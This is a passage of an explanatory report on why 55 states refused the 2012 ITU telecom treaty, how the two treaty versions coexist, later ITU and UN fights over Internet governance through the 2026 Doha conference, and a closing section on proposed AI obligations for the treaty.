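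The change is smaller than it looks. The 2008 statement praised the 1988 treaty and warned that anyone proposing to end or modify it had to weigh the proposal against the treaty's benefits. According to Hill, the United States argued from 1998 to 2010 that the rules worked well and did not need revising. Refusing the new version was consistent with that position because it left the old rules in force.

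The agenda had changed. The clauses that the United States cited with approval in 2008 covered matters such as networks, services, charging and special arrangements between operators. Kramer's five objections all concerned the Internet or clauses that might apply to it, not how operators bill each other.

### Did the wording decide it?

Several governments objected to specific parts of the text. Estonia cited Internet governance, security and bulk messages. The Philippines said the treaty departed from the country's position on several key principles. Sweden complained that the Internet Resolution quoted only part of the Tunis Agenda, and declared that the public Internet was outside the scope of the ITRs.

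The wording also seems to have mattered to undecided governments. ITU's *Final Transcript* (2012) of the last afternoon of negotiations shows Italy taking a "favorable approach" to what developing countries wanted and hoping to avoid a vote. The Netherlands said that keeping the sentence on human rights would make the outcome much easier to accept. That evening the conference kept the sentence but voted to add the right of access for states, and neither country signed.

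The access clause probably does not explain all 55 refusals. Only 33 delegations voted against it, so at least 22 of the non-signers did not. Kramer announced the American refusal minutes after that vote, but the five reasons he gave did not include the clause.

The list fits the final text poorly in other ways. The proposals on names and addresses had failed, so that complaint was about what other governments wanted. The Internet Resolution binds no state, and the ITU's staff would follow it whether or not the United States signed. In the oddest case, India's delegate said that India supported the new ITRs and four of the five Resolutions, but needed to go home and think about the fifth, on the Internet.

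A government that objected only to a clause on spam or security could have signed with a reservation. Qatar did something close to this, declaring that it accepted no obligation to enforce other states' domestic laws or to apply the treaty to anything except services open to the public. Its wording closely follows a declaration that the United States made when it signed the 1988 treaty, which CircleID's *Saying No to the ITRs* reproduces. The United States had therefore already used a way to sign while limiting the treaty's effects, but did not use it in Dubai.

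### Distrust of the ITU

The refusals make more sense as objections to the venue than to the wording. Kramer said that questions about Internet names and addresses "can only be legitimately handled through multi-stakeholder organizations". On that view, any text on the subject from a body where only states vote would have been unacceptable, however well drafted.

At the end of the conference, the show of name plates on the Internet Resolution and the later formal vote deepened the distrust because they went against Touré's assurances. *WCIT Watch Day 11*, from the American digital-rights group CDT, called the show of name plates a completely illegitimate way to adopt any proposal. It also quotes the British delegate: "My delegation came to work for revised ITRs. But not at any cost."

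Some signers gave the sceptics more reason for doubt. In its declaration, Russia called the Internet part of each state's national telecom infrastructure and reserved the right to make policy on Internet governance and to secure its "national Internet segment". The conference had kept this idea out of the treaty. At the closing session, Russia's delegate said that the future of the ITU had been at stake and "we have saved our Union". Saudi Arabia's delegate said the regulations made it "crystal clear" that the ITU had an important role. The treaty itself had no provisions on the Internet, as Touré correctly said, but governments deciding whether to sign also had to guess how other members would use it later.

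The distrust was narrow. Peru, Costa Rica, Albania and Serbia all promised to keep working with the ITU, and Italy acknowledged that earlier ITU resolutions had already given it some role on Internet issues. South Korea also had doubts but signed. It was satisfied with the outcome "except Internet issues", and said that such issues could also go to ICANN, the OECD and other forums. It was due to host the ITU's next Plenipotentiary Conference in 2014, which may have influenced its decision.

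Distrust of the ITU also cannot explain every absence from the list of signatories. Belarus, Gambia and Malawi gave no reason in the collected declarations and did not speak at the closing session.

### Allies, companies and legislatures

Alliances explain part of the European result. On the last afternoon, Italy was still hopeful and Estonia was openly worried, yet none of the 26 eligible EU members signed, and most made matching declarations. They appear to have coordinated their position. Turkey was the only NATO member that signed.

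Elsewhere, alliances with the United States made little difference. South Korea, Thailand, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Bahrain all had close security ties to Washington and still signed, which fits the finding in both statistical studies that such ties did not predict whether a state would sign.

South Africa's delegate, who also chaired the African group, went further. He alleged that countries had been "told not to sign", and that some delegates had received threatening messages and been labelled enemies of the Internet. He did not name the countries or the people who had pressed them, so the claim is hard to check. The finding that American aid swayed autocracies is at least consistent with his claim.

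Companies and advocacy groups did campaign against the treaty at home. Hulvey describes how Google lobbied against a larger role for the ITU, arguing that it would put "government handcuffs on the Net". Ermert reported that after the show of name plates, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, denounced an "Internet power grab". Access Now, one of the treaty's most active critics, attended as an observer on the Swedish delegation.

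American legislators agreed with the companies. US Representative Doris Matsui called any international authority over the Internet "troublesome", particularly if countries that practise censorship led the effort. The US Congress and the European Parliament both passed resolutions in 2012 against expanding the ITU's power over the Internet. Russia's delegate was probably referring to these when he complained in Dubai that some countries had adopted resolutions prejudging the result.

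It is hard to say how much this pressure changed. The US government had opposed ITU control of the Internet since at least the Tunis summit, so companies and Congress were urging a position it already held. They may still have made a late compromise harder, since a delegation that signed would have had to defend the treaty before a hostile Congress.

Domestic consultation in other countries did not reliably lead to refusal. The Philippines had built its position through meetings with companies and civil society, and Poland wanted to discuss the text with its public. In Kenya, members of an Internet-policy mailing list followed the debate live, and one, in the thread *US & UK Declare they will not make sign ITRs* (2012), praised the head of the Kenyan delegation for standing up for openness. But Brazil signed after holding more than 30 meetings with wider society and putting the draft out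 for public comment. Its delegate said the treaty was not a threat to anyone.

### The cost of staying out

Anthony Rutkowski, an American telecom consultant, argued on CircleID as the conference was ending that refusing to sign would have no real adverse consequences, and he cited American history. The United States stayed away from the telegraph conferences for decades because private companies ran its networks, and in 1932 it told other governments that it could not take on obligations on those companies' behalf. It first signed telegraph and telephone regulations in 1973, with limits on what it accepted, and attached the declaration that Qatar later echoed when signing in 1988. Rutkowski wanted the treaty to fail and said it had no real reason to exist, which differed from what his own government had told the ITU in 2008. But the precedents support his argument about the consequences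 of refusing.

The commercial stakes were also small. BusinessTech's *Global telecom treaty signed by 89 nations* (2012) reported that the treaty would have little effect on how carriers operated or how consumers used the web and made calls. States that refused to sign kept their ITU votes and their connections to other countries' networks.

The fact that staying out had few consequences cannot explain who refused, however, because this was equally true for the 89 states that signed. The two groups differed in what they thought they would gain. Egypt's delegate welcomed the provisions on accounting rates, charges and disputes between operators as good for developing countries. Botswana, which is landlocked and depends on its neighbours to reach undersea cables, welcomed a new Resolution on access for landlocked countries. Sudan, which was under several embargoes, valued the sentence on the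 right of access. Rich countries with competitive phone markets had much less to gain from these measures, so even a small worry about the Internet could outweigh the benefits.

The consequences of signing probably mattered most to the delegations that wanted to consult their capitals. A state that signed and then did nothing would fall under the 36-month rule on presumed consent, unless it had ruled this out in a declaration, as the United Arab Emirates and Thailand did. A state that did not sign faced no deadline and could join at any time, so not signing was the safer choice for an undecided government.

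## What happened to the treaty after the split?

Two versions of the ITRs are now in force. The 2012 version took effect on 1 January 2015 for the states that had accepted it, and the 1988 version still applies to everyone else. Since 2017, three successive Expert Groups have held sixteen meetings about the treaty, but ITU members still disagree on whether to rewrite it, abolish it or leave it alone.

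### Who accepted the 2012 version

Under the 36-month rule on presumed consent, signers that had not announced a decision by the end of 2017 counted as having accepted the new text from January 1, 2018. In April 2018, 91 member states were parties to it, according to ITU's *Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations (EG‑ITRs)*.

That is two more than signed in Dubai, so at least two states joined later without having signed. More did if some signers stayed out, as the United Arab Emirates and Thailand could have done under the declarations they made in Dubai. Either way, the total had barely changed in more than five years. The ITU had 193 members at the time, so about 47% had accepted the 2012 version and the other 102 remained under the 1988 one. A few more may have joined since.

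### Which rules apply between two countries

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties, covers this situation in Article 30. If two states have accepted both an earlier and a later treaty on the same subject, the later one prevails where the two conflict. If one of them has accepted only the earlier treaty, that treaty governs their dealings because it is the only one they share.

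Algeria signed the 2012 treaty in Dubai, and Albania did not. Both had already accepted the 1988 regulations, Algeria in 1992 and Albania in 1999, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *International Telecommunications Regulations*. If Algeria has since fully consented to the 2012 treaty and Albania has stayed out, the two countries would deal with each other under the 1988 rules. Algeria and Angola, which also signed in Dubai, would deal with each other under the 2012 rules. For a phone call from Angola through Algeria to Albania, the 2012 rules would govern what Angola and Algeria owe each other, and the 1988 rules would govern what each of them and Albania owe each other.

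If bulk email from Albania clogged Algeria's international links, Algeria could not rely on the 2012 article on spam, because Albania never agreed to it. If the email came from Angola, which did agree, Algeria could rely on the article but would gain little, since states only "should endeavour" to act against spam.

The price of a call probably does not depend on the treaty version either. Both versions let governments allow special arrangements, under Article 9 of the 1988 text and Article 13 of the 2012 text. An Algerian phone company can therefore sign much the same contract with an Albanian company as with an Angolan one.

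Some duties do not apply between pairs of countries. Under the 2012 version, for example, states are meant to promote clear information for customers about roaming prices. Algeria can do this for all its customers, including those travelling to Albania, without breaking any 1988 rule. The two versions would conflict only if a state had to break one to obey the other. Such cases are hard to construct because most obligations in both texts are loose.

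Some large ITU members, including the United States, have never ratified the Vienna Convention, but Article 54 of the ITU Constitution leads to the same result for them.

### Three Expert Groups

The ITU reviews the ITRs periodically under Resolution 146 of its Plenipotentiary Conference. Following the 2014 version of that Resolution, the ITU Council created the first Expert Group, which was open to all member states and Sector Members. Fernando Borjón of Mexico chaired its four meetings in 2017 and 2018. According to ITU's *Expert Group on ITRs*, the Council asked the group to review the 2012 ITRs against changes in technology and national regulation, analyse the text legally, and look for conflicts between the obligations of states bound by different versions.

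Russia was sure there was a conflict. In its comments on the draft final report, the Russian Federation (2017) wanted members to recognise the conflict, as a first step towards consensus on ending the "dual situation". The group reported in 2018, and that year's Plenipotentiary Conference continued the review.

Lwando Bbuku of Zambia chaired the next group, which met six times between 2019 and 2022. One proposal to its first meeting, which ITU published, was to merge the two versions. Its sponsors argued that the two could be combined because the 2012 changes were "simply meant to update" the 1988 text and to add matters that had not existed then. The refusal of 55 states to sign the 2012 version suggests that not everyone shared this view. The drafters of a merged text would have had to keep or drop the clauses on spam, security and states' right of access, and either choice would probably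 have lost them the support of one of the two camps.

The 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, in Bucharest, extended the review again. The latest Expert Group, under Shahira Selim of Egypt, met six times between October 2023 and January 2026. Its mandate allowed it to consider new trends that might affect the treaty, data on whether operators and governments still use it, and whether its general principles remain relevant. Some members wanted to review the treaty provision by provision, but others held that the mandate did not cover this.

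ITU's March 2026 final report on the group lists 56 written contributions, excluding agendas and the chair's own drafts. Hill, the former ITU official who had defended the Dubai text, submitted 24 of them, including six of the seven at the February 2025 meeting.

### Does anyone still use the treaty?

Both sides submitted surveys. In 2024 eight European governments, including the Czech Republic, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, submitted a survey of operators in their region. It found no operator that used the ITRs, and no case in which having two versions of the treaty had caused the industry a problem.

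A year later, Armenia, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan submitted a survey with the executive committee of the Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), the body for post-Soviet telecom administrations. They reported that operators in their region apply the treaty. Some commercial contracts there refer directly to the ITRs and related ITU standards, and others apply the treaty's provisions without naming it. Several agreements between governments in the region also cite the ITRs.

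The two findings can both be true. Phone companies in the EU have competed for decades and settle their terms by contract, while governments in much of the post-Soviet region stayed closer to their operators and to the older way of doing business. The surveys may also have counted different things. If a contract can apply the ITRs without mentioning them, a researcher who counts only explicit references may find no use of them, even though a broader search would nearly always find some.

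Neither survey is strong evidence about use of the treaty worldwide. The final report does not give the questions or the number of operators that answered, and governments with a settled opinion of the treaty ran both surveys. Use elsewhere is even less clear. Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and Tanzania submitted a joint paper on use in 2024, and some members told the group that operators in their own countries rely on the treaty. Others said that the vast majority of operators worldwide now rely on commercial agreements instead. If so, use has probably fallen since 2008, when the United States told the ITU that its carriers regularly cited the ITRs.

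Canada was among the members that thought the treaty had played little part in the spread of telecom services, even in the past. In a statement annexed to ITU's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Expert Group* (2025), it said it had held this view since the Dubai conference.

The European finding that two versions cause no problems is more persuasive than the finding that nobody uses the treaty. A company that had run into trouble would have had an obvious reason to complain, and the members who want a single text gave no example of such trouble in the final report. They argued mainly that the treaty should work like the Radio Regulations, which all members apply, and that having two versions hinders the ITRs and harms the ITU's image.

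### What a new version might contain

The members who wanted a revision were more interested in adding new subjects than in tidying up the 1988 or 2012 text. In September 2025 Russia proposed adding artificial intelligence, large satellite constellations in low orbits, Internet-based calling and messaging services, network security, and non-discriminatory access to telecom services. Russia, Belarus and Kyrgyzstan also wanted the final report to mention ways of verifying who is using a service. Côte d'Ivoire, Cameroon, South Africa and Tanzania had also raised satellites in a 2024 paper.

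Opponents answered that a treaty is too rigid for fast-changing technology, and that governments were already discussing these subjects elsewhere. Supporters pointed to the Radio Regulations, which states revise regularly because they need each other's cooperation to avoid interference, but most of the objectors saw no such need for the ITRs.

A rule on satellites or messaging services would also need acceptance from the countries where the main providers are based. American companies run many of the largest such services, and the United States has not joined the 2012 version adopted in Dubai. Governments that accepted a new rule could apply it to foreign companies operating on their territory, but they can already do that under their own laws.

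Even Hill, the treaty's best-known defender, would scrap much of it. In a statement annexed to the final report, he listed 35 of the 2012 version's 77 numbered paragraphs as no longer relevant, along with the whole appendix on accounting. He included most of the rules on accounting rates because only certain countries still use them, and those countries could put them in national law or regional agreements.

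Hill's additions were much more ambitious than his cuts. He would replace the short article on security with at least 19 commitments. These would require states to avoid mandating "backdoors" in mass-market technology, hold back on developing cyber weapons, and leave other countries' emergency response teams alone. A government that refused to sign a one-sentence duty to "endeavour" to keep networks secure would be unlikely to accept this list from the same organisation.

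### Four options and no agreement

By January 2026 the group's members could agree only on how to describe their disagreement. According to ITU's report on the last meeting, members argued over whether they had already approved the text the previous September. The United States asked how much the three-year exercise had cost, and other members replied that finances were outside the group's remit. Eight European governments welcomed the draft because it "correctly reflects that no consensus exists".

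The final report lists four possible ways forward, in no particular order:

- suspend discussion of the ITRs, since there is no consensus
- suspend discussion until there is a consensus
- convene another Expert Group to look for one
- convene a new world conference to revise, streamline or abolish the treaty

Under the last option, the same conference could expand the treaty or get rid of it. Egypt had suggested a cheap way to get rid of it, a "mini" conference held alongside the ITU's next standards assembly to strip out the treaty's substance or, if possible, abolish it altogether. The proposal did not win over the treaty's critics. A government that ignores the ITRs gains little from abolishing them, and a conference called to abolish them could end up expanding them.

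The group did not recommend any of the four options, but the RCC's announcement, *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026), calls them "recommendations" and merges the two suspension options into one.

### What each side wanted from Doha

The RCC wanted a new conference. In a statement attached to the final report, it argued that the ITRs should keep evolving and that states have a legal right to revise a treaty they belong to, even if other parties have lost interest. It complained that some countries were negotiating technology treaties among themselves, closed to outsiders, while giving up on such rules inside the ITU, and that this left developing countries with nothing. States that preferred the 1988 rules could keep them. The RCC suggested that the country hosting the 2028 standards assembly could also host the treaty conference.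 Uzbekistan, which had joined several of the post-Soviet contributions, had offered to host that assembly, according to a list of Council documents (ITU, 2026).

Legally, the RCC is right. But if the same governments stayed out again, three versions of the treaty would be in force, and each pair of countries would have to work out the latest one that both had accepted. The RCC's plan would give willing states a more modern agreement with one another, which they could also have made through a regional treaty, but it would not bind the countries that have stayed out since 2012.

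In June 2026, EU ministers approved the Council of the European Union's *EU Lines to Take in view of the ITU Plenipotentiary Conference 2026* (2026), which commits the EU to oppose both a new conference and any "substantive revision" of the ITRs, and to focus on existing instruments. The document gives no reasons for this position.

The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet and belongs to two ITU sectors, warned in its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) that a new conference could repeat the 2012 split and open the way to treaty rules on matters that it thinks engineers and multistakeholder bodies handle better. Another split looks likely because neither camp had moved much. Whether a conference would lead to new Internet rules is harder to predict, since the most far-reaching proposals in 2012 failed even though a majority signed the resulting treaty.

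On 7 November, two days before the conference opened and almost three weeks after the deadline for proposals, a group of African governments submitted an amendment to Resolution 146. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* described it as a proposal to amend the framework for reviewing the treaty, which could mean either a fourth Expert Group or a new treaty conference. Ghana had supported revising the ITRs since the third Expert Group's first meeting in 2023, but that does not show that the whole African group was asking for a conference in 2026.

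### What Doha decided

The outcome on the ITRs was not public in early December 2026. The conference ended on 27 November, and the ITU posted the provisional Final Acts that day, but only authorised users can open them. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* found that the ITU's closing announcement did not explain how delegates had settled the competing proposals.

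Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the Final Acts, but those cover everything the conference decided, so a signature is not evidence of a government's view of the ITRs. If there was a vote on holding a new conference, it could have been close. If all 89 Dubai signers had attended and voted in favor, they would have been one short of a majority of the 179 delegations, though the ITU counts only votes for and against. Several of the signers, such as South Korea, had been lukewarm about the Internet parts of the Dubai outcome and might not have wanted another conference.

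The announcement included no decision to reopen the treaty, which would have been among the most contentious results of the Doha meeting. This is weak evidence that delegates did not call a new conference. It does not show whether the ITU extended, suspended or ended the review, because any of these could have happened without drawing much attention. Whatever delegates put into Resolution 146, it did not change the treaty, and both the 1988 and 2012 versions remain in force.

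## Who won the argument over the ITU's role in the Internet?

The defenders of multistakeholder governance won most of the argument. No treaty gives the ITU control over Internet names, addresses or protocols, and the attempts since 2012 to move toward such a treaty have failed. But governments still control the networks on their own territory about as tightly as they choose, and the ITU still works on Internet matters through Resolutions and voluntary standards.

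### From São Paulo to the end of the American contract

The American position became harder to defend in June 2013, six months after the Dubai conference, when newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. The documents revealed mass surveillance of Internet traffic, and later stories reported that the agency had spied on Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The surveillance did not depend on the US contract with ICANN, but it made American oversight of any part of the Internet look much worse.

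Brazil had signed the Dubai treaty and could have taken its complaint to the ITU, but it chose to work with ICANN instead. In April 2014 it hosted NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo where governments, companies, engineers and civil society groups each had their own microphone and took turns speaking. The nonbinding closing statement endorsed multistakeholder governance and an open process for ending US oversight of ICANN. Russia and Cuba rejected the statement, and India did not endorse it.

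The United States had already offered, in March 2014, to give up its role if ICANN's community produced an acceptable plan. It ruled out any plan that put a government-led or intergovernmental body in its place, which excluded the ITU from the start.

That autumn the ITU held its Plenipotentiary Conference in Busan, South Korea. India proposed that countries should be able to keep domestic Internet traffic within their borders and tell which country an Internet address belonged to. This might have protected some traffic from foreign spying, but it would have meant reorganising addresses and routes around national borders. The conference did not adopt the proposal and made only modest changes to the existing Internet Resolutions. It also elected Houlin Zhao of China, who ran unopposed, as Secretary-General.

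Some groups outside government saw a useful role for the ITU. Best Bits' *ITU transparency and openness* (2014), a statement by civil society groups from around the world, called the Busan conference a historic opportunity to work on closing the digital divide.

The plan that ICANN's community finished in 2016 replaced American oversight with a procedure that lets groups representing address registries, the domain-name industry, Internet users and governments jointly reject ICANN's budget or remove its directors. Some American politicians, including Senator Ted Cruz, objected that the plan would give authoritarian governments more influence. Four US states asked a court to stop the change and lost, and the contract expired at the end of September 2016.

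Alexander (2026), the career official who managed the handover for the US government, argues in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that the handover "defanged" the charge that Washington controlled the Internet. It did remove the most obvious grievance, but ICANN is still a Californian corporation subject to American courts and sanctions law, so governments that objected to US jurisdiction as well as to the contract still had a complaint.

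### New IP

The next challenge came in September 2019, when the Chinese network-equipment company Huawei, together with China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry, presented a plan called "New IP" to the ITU's standardisation sector. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules by which networks address and forward packets of data. It does not guarantee when, or even whether, a packet will arrive. Huawei argued that future uses such as remote surgery and holographic calls would need guaranteed delivery times, addresses of varying length and security built into the network.

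The IETF, which maintains the existing protocol, replied in 2020 that it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet these needs. Critics also worried that if packets carried more information for networks to read and act on, an operator or a government could more easily identify a user and cut them off. Russia supported the proposal, while the United States, the United Kingdom and other European governments opposed it.

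The ITU's study groups did not agree to take up the work, and later versions under other names also failed. This happened while Zhao was Secretary-General, which suggests that the nationality of the ITU's head matters less than its members' willingness to agree. The IETF's position probably mattered too. A new protocol would have had little effect, even with the ITU's approval, unless equipment makers and network operators around the world adopted it.

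### The election of 2022

ITU members chose Zhao's successor in Bucharest in September 2022. The American candidate, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, ran the ITU's development work. The Russian candidate, Rashid Ismailov, was a former deputy minister of communications who had also worked for Huawei. A year earlier, Russia and China had jointly called for a larger ITU role in Internet governance and for each state's right to regulate its "national segment" of the Internet.

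Bogdan-Martin won by 139 votes to 25. The ballot was secret, but she must have had support from both camps. Only 104 of the ITU's 193 members at the time had not signed the Dubai treaty, so at least 35 of her votes came from states that had.

Those states may have voted this way without changing their minds about the Internet. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months earlier, and some delegations may have been voting to protest the invasion. Bogdan-Martin's record in the development sector would also have appealed to poorer countries.

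At the same conference, 28 states, including the United States, Germany, South Korea and Mexico, opposed making cybersecurity a separate priority in the ITU's strategic plan (ITU, 2022). They proposed spreading security work across the other priorities. They appear to have succeeded, because the Internet Society was still campaigning in 2026 against proposals to make cybersecurity a separate priority.

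### Two agreements in New York

The argument then continued in the UN General Assembly, where states also have one vote each. In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy annexed to the wider Pact for the Future. During the negotiations, some of the Internet's best-known engineers had warned that governments were dominating the process and might centralise control of the Internet. The final text says that Internet governance must remain global and multistakeholder.

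Russia tried at the last moment to add a clause to the Pact that would have barred the UN from intervening in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted 143 to 7 not to consider it.

The second agreement came out of a review of the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, twenty years after its Tunis meeting had left the role of governments ambiguous. The Assembly adopted it by consensus on 17 December 2025, according to ITU's *WSIS+20 Review*. The main bargain, according to CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document*, concerned the Internet Governance Forum, which had depended on temporary mandates that the UN renewed in 2010 and 2015. The Assembly made the forum permanent and asked the Secretary-General to propose a way of funding it.

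Some governments wanted the Forum to include a track for governments, partly to provide the "enhanced cooperation" they had been promised in Tunis. Others thought this would undermine the Forum's multistakeholder character. The compromise calls for the Forum to facilitate a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders".

Gahnberg (2026) warned in *From Commitments to Practice*, a post for the Internet Society, that the dialogue could create a two-tier system, in which governments might settle a question among themselves before the wider discussion with companies and civil society groups began. But the Forum makes no binding decisions, so even an exclusive dialogue would have little formal power. The Forum's first meeting as a permanent body was due in Nairobi in mid-December 2026.

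Both camps could claim some success. The Internet Society's *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF* welcomed the WSIS+20 text. The RCC, the body for post-Soviet telecom administrations, had wanted a new treaty conference, but it noted its contribution to the text in *WSIS+20 Review Concludes as UN General Assembly Adopts Final Resolution by Consensus* (2025). African governments also welcomed the outcome, according to Kamau in *U.N. General Assembly Adopts WSIS+20; ICANN Highlights the Role of Collaboration*.

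Despite the consensus, many countries had objections to the text. Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* reports that the United States disassociated itself from various provisions and had significant reservations about international standards for Internet governance. The Group of 77 and China regretted that the text omitted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, an idea from environmental law under which richer countries take on more responsibility. Saudi Arabia, Iran and Nigeria objected to language on gender and human rights.

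### What Doha was asked to decide

ICANN's staff saw the ITU's November 2026 conference in Doha as a test of whether governments would carry the New York language into ITU texts. They were mainly concerned about the ITU Council's working group on Internet policy. Only member states can join the group, though it consults others, and it may not deal with the technical running of the Internet. In ICANN's *Geopolitical, Legislative, and Regulatory Developments Update* (2026), a staff member said delegates would discuss whether to renew the group, widen its remit, let it make decisions or open it to everyone. Some had already suggested that it discuss Internet standards and issue recommendations.

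The group's recent work looks less dramatic. A report to the ITU Council (ITU, 2026) covers two meetings. At the first, in September 2025, members discussed how to improve connections for landlocked developing countries. At the second, in January 2026, they asked the secretariat to help assess what the New York review meant for the group's remit.

Governments also filed amendments to the ITU's standing Internet Resolutions. According to CircleID's *ITU Receives New IPv6 and Internet Governance Proposals Ahead of November Conference*, China wanted to change the Resolution on domain names in non-Latin scripts. Arab and Asia-Pacific states submitted rival amendments on IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, which has far more addresses. African and Asia-Pacific states proposed changes to the Resolution on carrying out the summit's goals. The proposals' titles alone do not show whether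 they would have expanded the ITU's role, and some of the work under these Resolutions is uncontroversial. For example, the ITU trains network operators to use IPv6, working in the Arab region with RIPE NCC, a regional address registry.

As with the treaty review, the outcome of these proposals was not public in early December. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, reported that member states had reached consensus on the conference's priorities. If that consensus extended to the Internet Resolutions, the most far-reaching changes probably failed, because the United States and its allies would not have agreed to them.

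The elections in Doha favoured the defenders. Bogdan-Martin won a second term, Estonia's Nele Leosk unseated Zimbabwe's Cosmas Zavazava as head of the development sector, and Russia was shut out. Alexander concludes that "democratic nations" control the ITU's leadership and that the US, overall, "has prevailed". The first claim doesn't account for the new deputy, Adel Darwish of Bahrain, a monarchy that co-sponsored the 2012 draft giving states the right to manage the Internet. The second fits the record on names and protocols, though Alexander wrote before the conference had finished work on the Resolutions.

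### The case for a larger ITU role

At the ITU, Botswana has the same vote as the United States. At ICANN, governments sit on an advisory committee, and the board can reject even their unanimous advice with a 60% vote. Eight South American countries, for example, objected to the retailer Amazon running the Internet domain ".amazon". ICANN first accepted governments' advice against the application, but an independent panel sided with the company in 2017, and ICANN eventually approved the domain. The eight countries might have had a much better chance of blocking it in a body where states had the final say.

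Anyone can take part in the standards bodies in principle, but gaining influence at the IETF takes years of technical work. Large companies, mostly in rich countries and China, can pay engineers to do that work. A small telecom ministry usually cannot, and an ITU meeting may be the only place where it has a seat and an interpreter.

Private institutions can also fail the regions that depend on them. AFRINIC, the registry that distributes Internet addresses in Africa, spent years in litigation with a company that held a large block of its addresses. AFRINIC went without a working board, and a court in Mauritius put it into receivership in 2023. African governments had little formal power to fix the problem. In September 2025, according to ITU minutes, one member asked for the agenda of the Council's Internet working group to reflect its statement on AFRINIC.

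The grievance is real, but the argument that the ITU is the remedy is weak. Votes at the ITU belong to governments, which may not represent their citizens, and some of the governments most eager for ITU authority restrict what their citizens can read. Equal votes have not always brought African states influence at the ITU either, since the Doha elections left them without a place in its top leadership. Control over domain names would do little for the 2.2 billion people who, by the Internet Society's count, are still offline, mostly because of cost, missing infrastructure or a lack of skills.

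### The case for the existing model

Defenders of the current model can point to institutions that work. About three-quarters of the world's people now use the Internet, up from roughly a third in 2012, and the system of names and addresses kept functioning throughout. This shows that the Internet could expand greatly without an intergovernmental authority, but it doesn't prove the model is superior, because cheap smartphones and investment by operators explain most of the growth. The Internet Society adds that anyone can read and use IETF standards without paying or joining, which matters to a small company in a poor country.

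ICANN has also shown some independence from governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Ukraine asked it to revoke Russia's national domains. ICANN refused, saying its role was to keep the Internet working, not to impose sanctions. A body of states might have put the same request to a political vote.

Defenders also argue that ITU rules could harm the countries they are meant to help. The Internet Society thinks that charging networks for the traffic they send would raise costs for smaller operators and hurt users in developing countries. South Korea's experience offers some support for this view. It introduced such charges between its operators in 2016, and the American video-streaming service Twitch closed its Korean business in 2024, blaming network fees that it said were ten times higher than in most other countries.

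The best-known argument against a larger ITU role is that governments that filter the Internet would help write the rules. They could cite an international text to justify filtering, or build it into the Internet's technical design. The risk of giving them a justification is real but easy to exaggerate, because China and others built extensive censorship without any authority from the ITU. Filtering built into the design is a more serious danger, because a network operator can ignore a bad voluntary standard but would find it much harder to ignore one that its government had a treaty obligation to enforce.

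This is a good argument against giving the ITU binding power over names and protocols, but a weaker one against letting it discuss them. Defenders have sometimes opposed both, and so have offered little to governments that want a place to raise problems like AFRINIC's.

### What is settled

The argument over treaty control of Internet names, addresses and protocols is nearly settled, with the opponents of such control prevailing. India's proposal failed in Busan, the United States handed its ICANN role to a private body, and New IP never became an ITU standard. The UN then endorsed multistakeholder governance twice in fifteen months. A new treaty conference could reopen the subject, but a majority at the ITU could not transfer ICANN's work by treaty, because the United States, where ICANN is based, would almost certainly refuse to be bound.

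### What is not settled

The question of national control over networks remains unsettled, but the states that lost in Dubai have taken much of what they wanted through their own laws. Russia failed to get its "national segment" into the 2012 treaty, but a 2019 Russian law requires Internet providers to install state-supplied equipment that can filter and reroute traffic. The New York text of 2025 urges states to refrain from Internet shutdowns and unlawful surveillance, but it is not binding. Multistakeholder bodies coordinate what the world's networks need to have in common, but they cannot stop a government from blocking sites or disconnecting a city.

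The reach of the ITU's voluntary texts is also unresolved. In the year to March 2026, the ITU's standardisation sector approved 399 new or revised Recommendations and other texts on all its subjects. One of its study groups is drafting guidelines on how online services might contribute to the cost of telecom networks, an idea that the European operators' association failed to get into the 2012 treaty. Another group is working on the use of telephone numbers as identifiers by messaging apps and similar services. The ITU also counts incidents in which someone was denied access to Internet resources, a modest counterpart to the right that Sudan and Cuba sought in Dubai. It has recorded 37 since 2009, and none in the latest reporting period.

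Non-binding ITU texts can gain force later. A government can copy a Recommendation into national law or require it in public contracts, and under World Trade Organization rules, countries are generally expected to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards. This gives the ITU more influence in countries that lack the staff to write their own rules. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union*, a guide by a civil society group, says the ITU's role in Internet and digital governance has grown over the past decade. The DNS Research Federation thought the ITU's 2024 standards assembly went surprisingly well for defenders of the existing model but left the ITU well placed to set standards for emerging technologies.

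Many of these texts have little effect, however. The ITU helped administer ENUM, a system for looking up telephone numbers through the Internet's domain names. In February 2026, the responsible study group had evidence that nobody was using ENUM and decided to ask member states whether to close it.

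## What has the ITU done about artificial intelligence?

The ITU has adopted Resolutions on AI, drafted voluntary standards and built a large annual summit, but none of this binds states. The closest thing to a request for binding rules came from Richard Hill, the former ITU official who had defended the Dubai treaty. Between 2023 and 2026, Hill urged the latest Expert Group to consider adding obligations on AI to the ITRs, and he raised the idea in some form for each of its six meetings.

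### Hill's three duties

Article 3.3 of the 2012 treaty lets telecom operators agree among themselves on the routes their traffic takes. Hill wanted to replace it with one duty about telephone numbers and three about AI. Hill (2025), in *Call for AI Red Lines*, gave the AI duties as follows:

- States "shall endeavour to ensure" that AI systems used for the international telecom network are transparent. People should be able to tell when AI has produced something, and disclosure should extend to training data and model architectures.
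- States "shall ensure" that the builders of these systems are "accountable for the outputs produced".
- States "shall ensure" that no AI system has "full autonomous control" of the network's critical parts, including basic telecom infrastructure.

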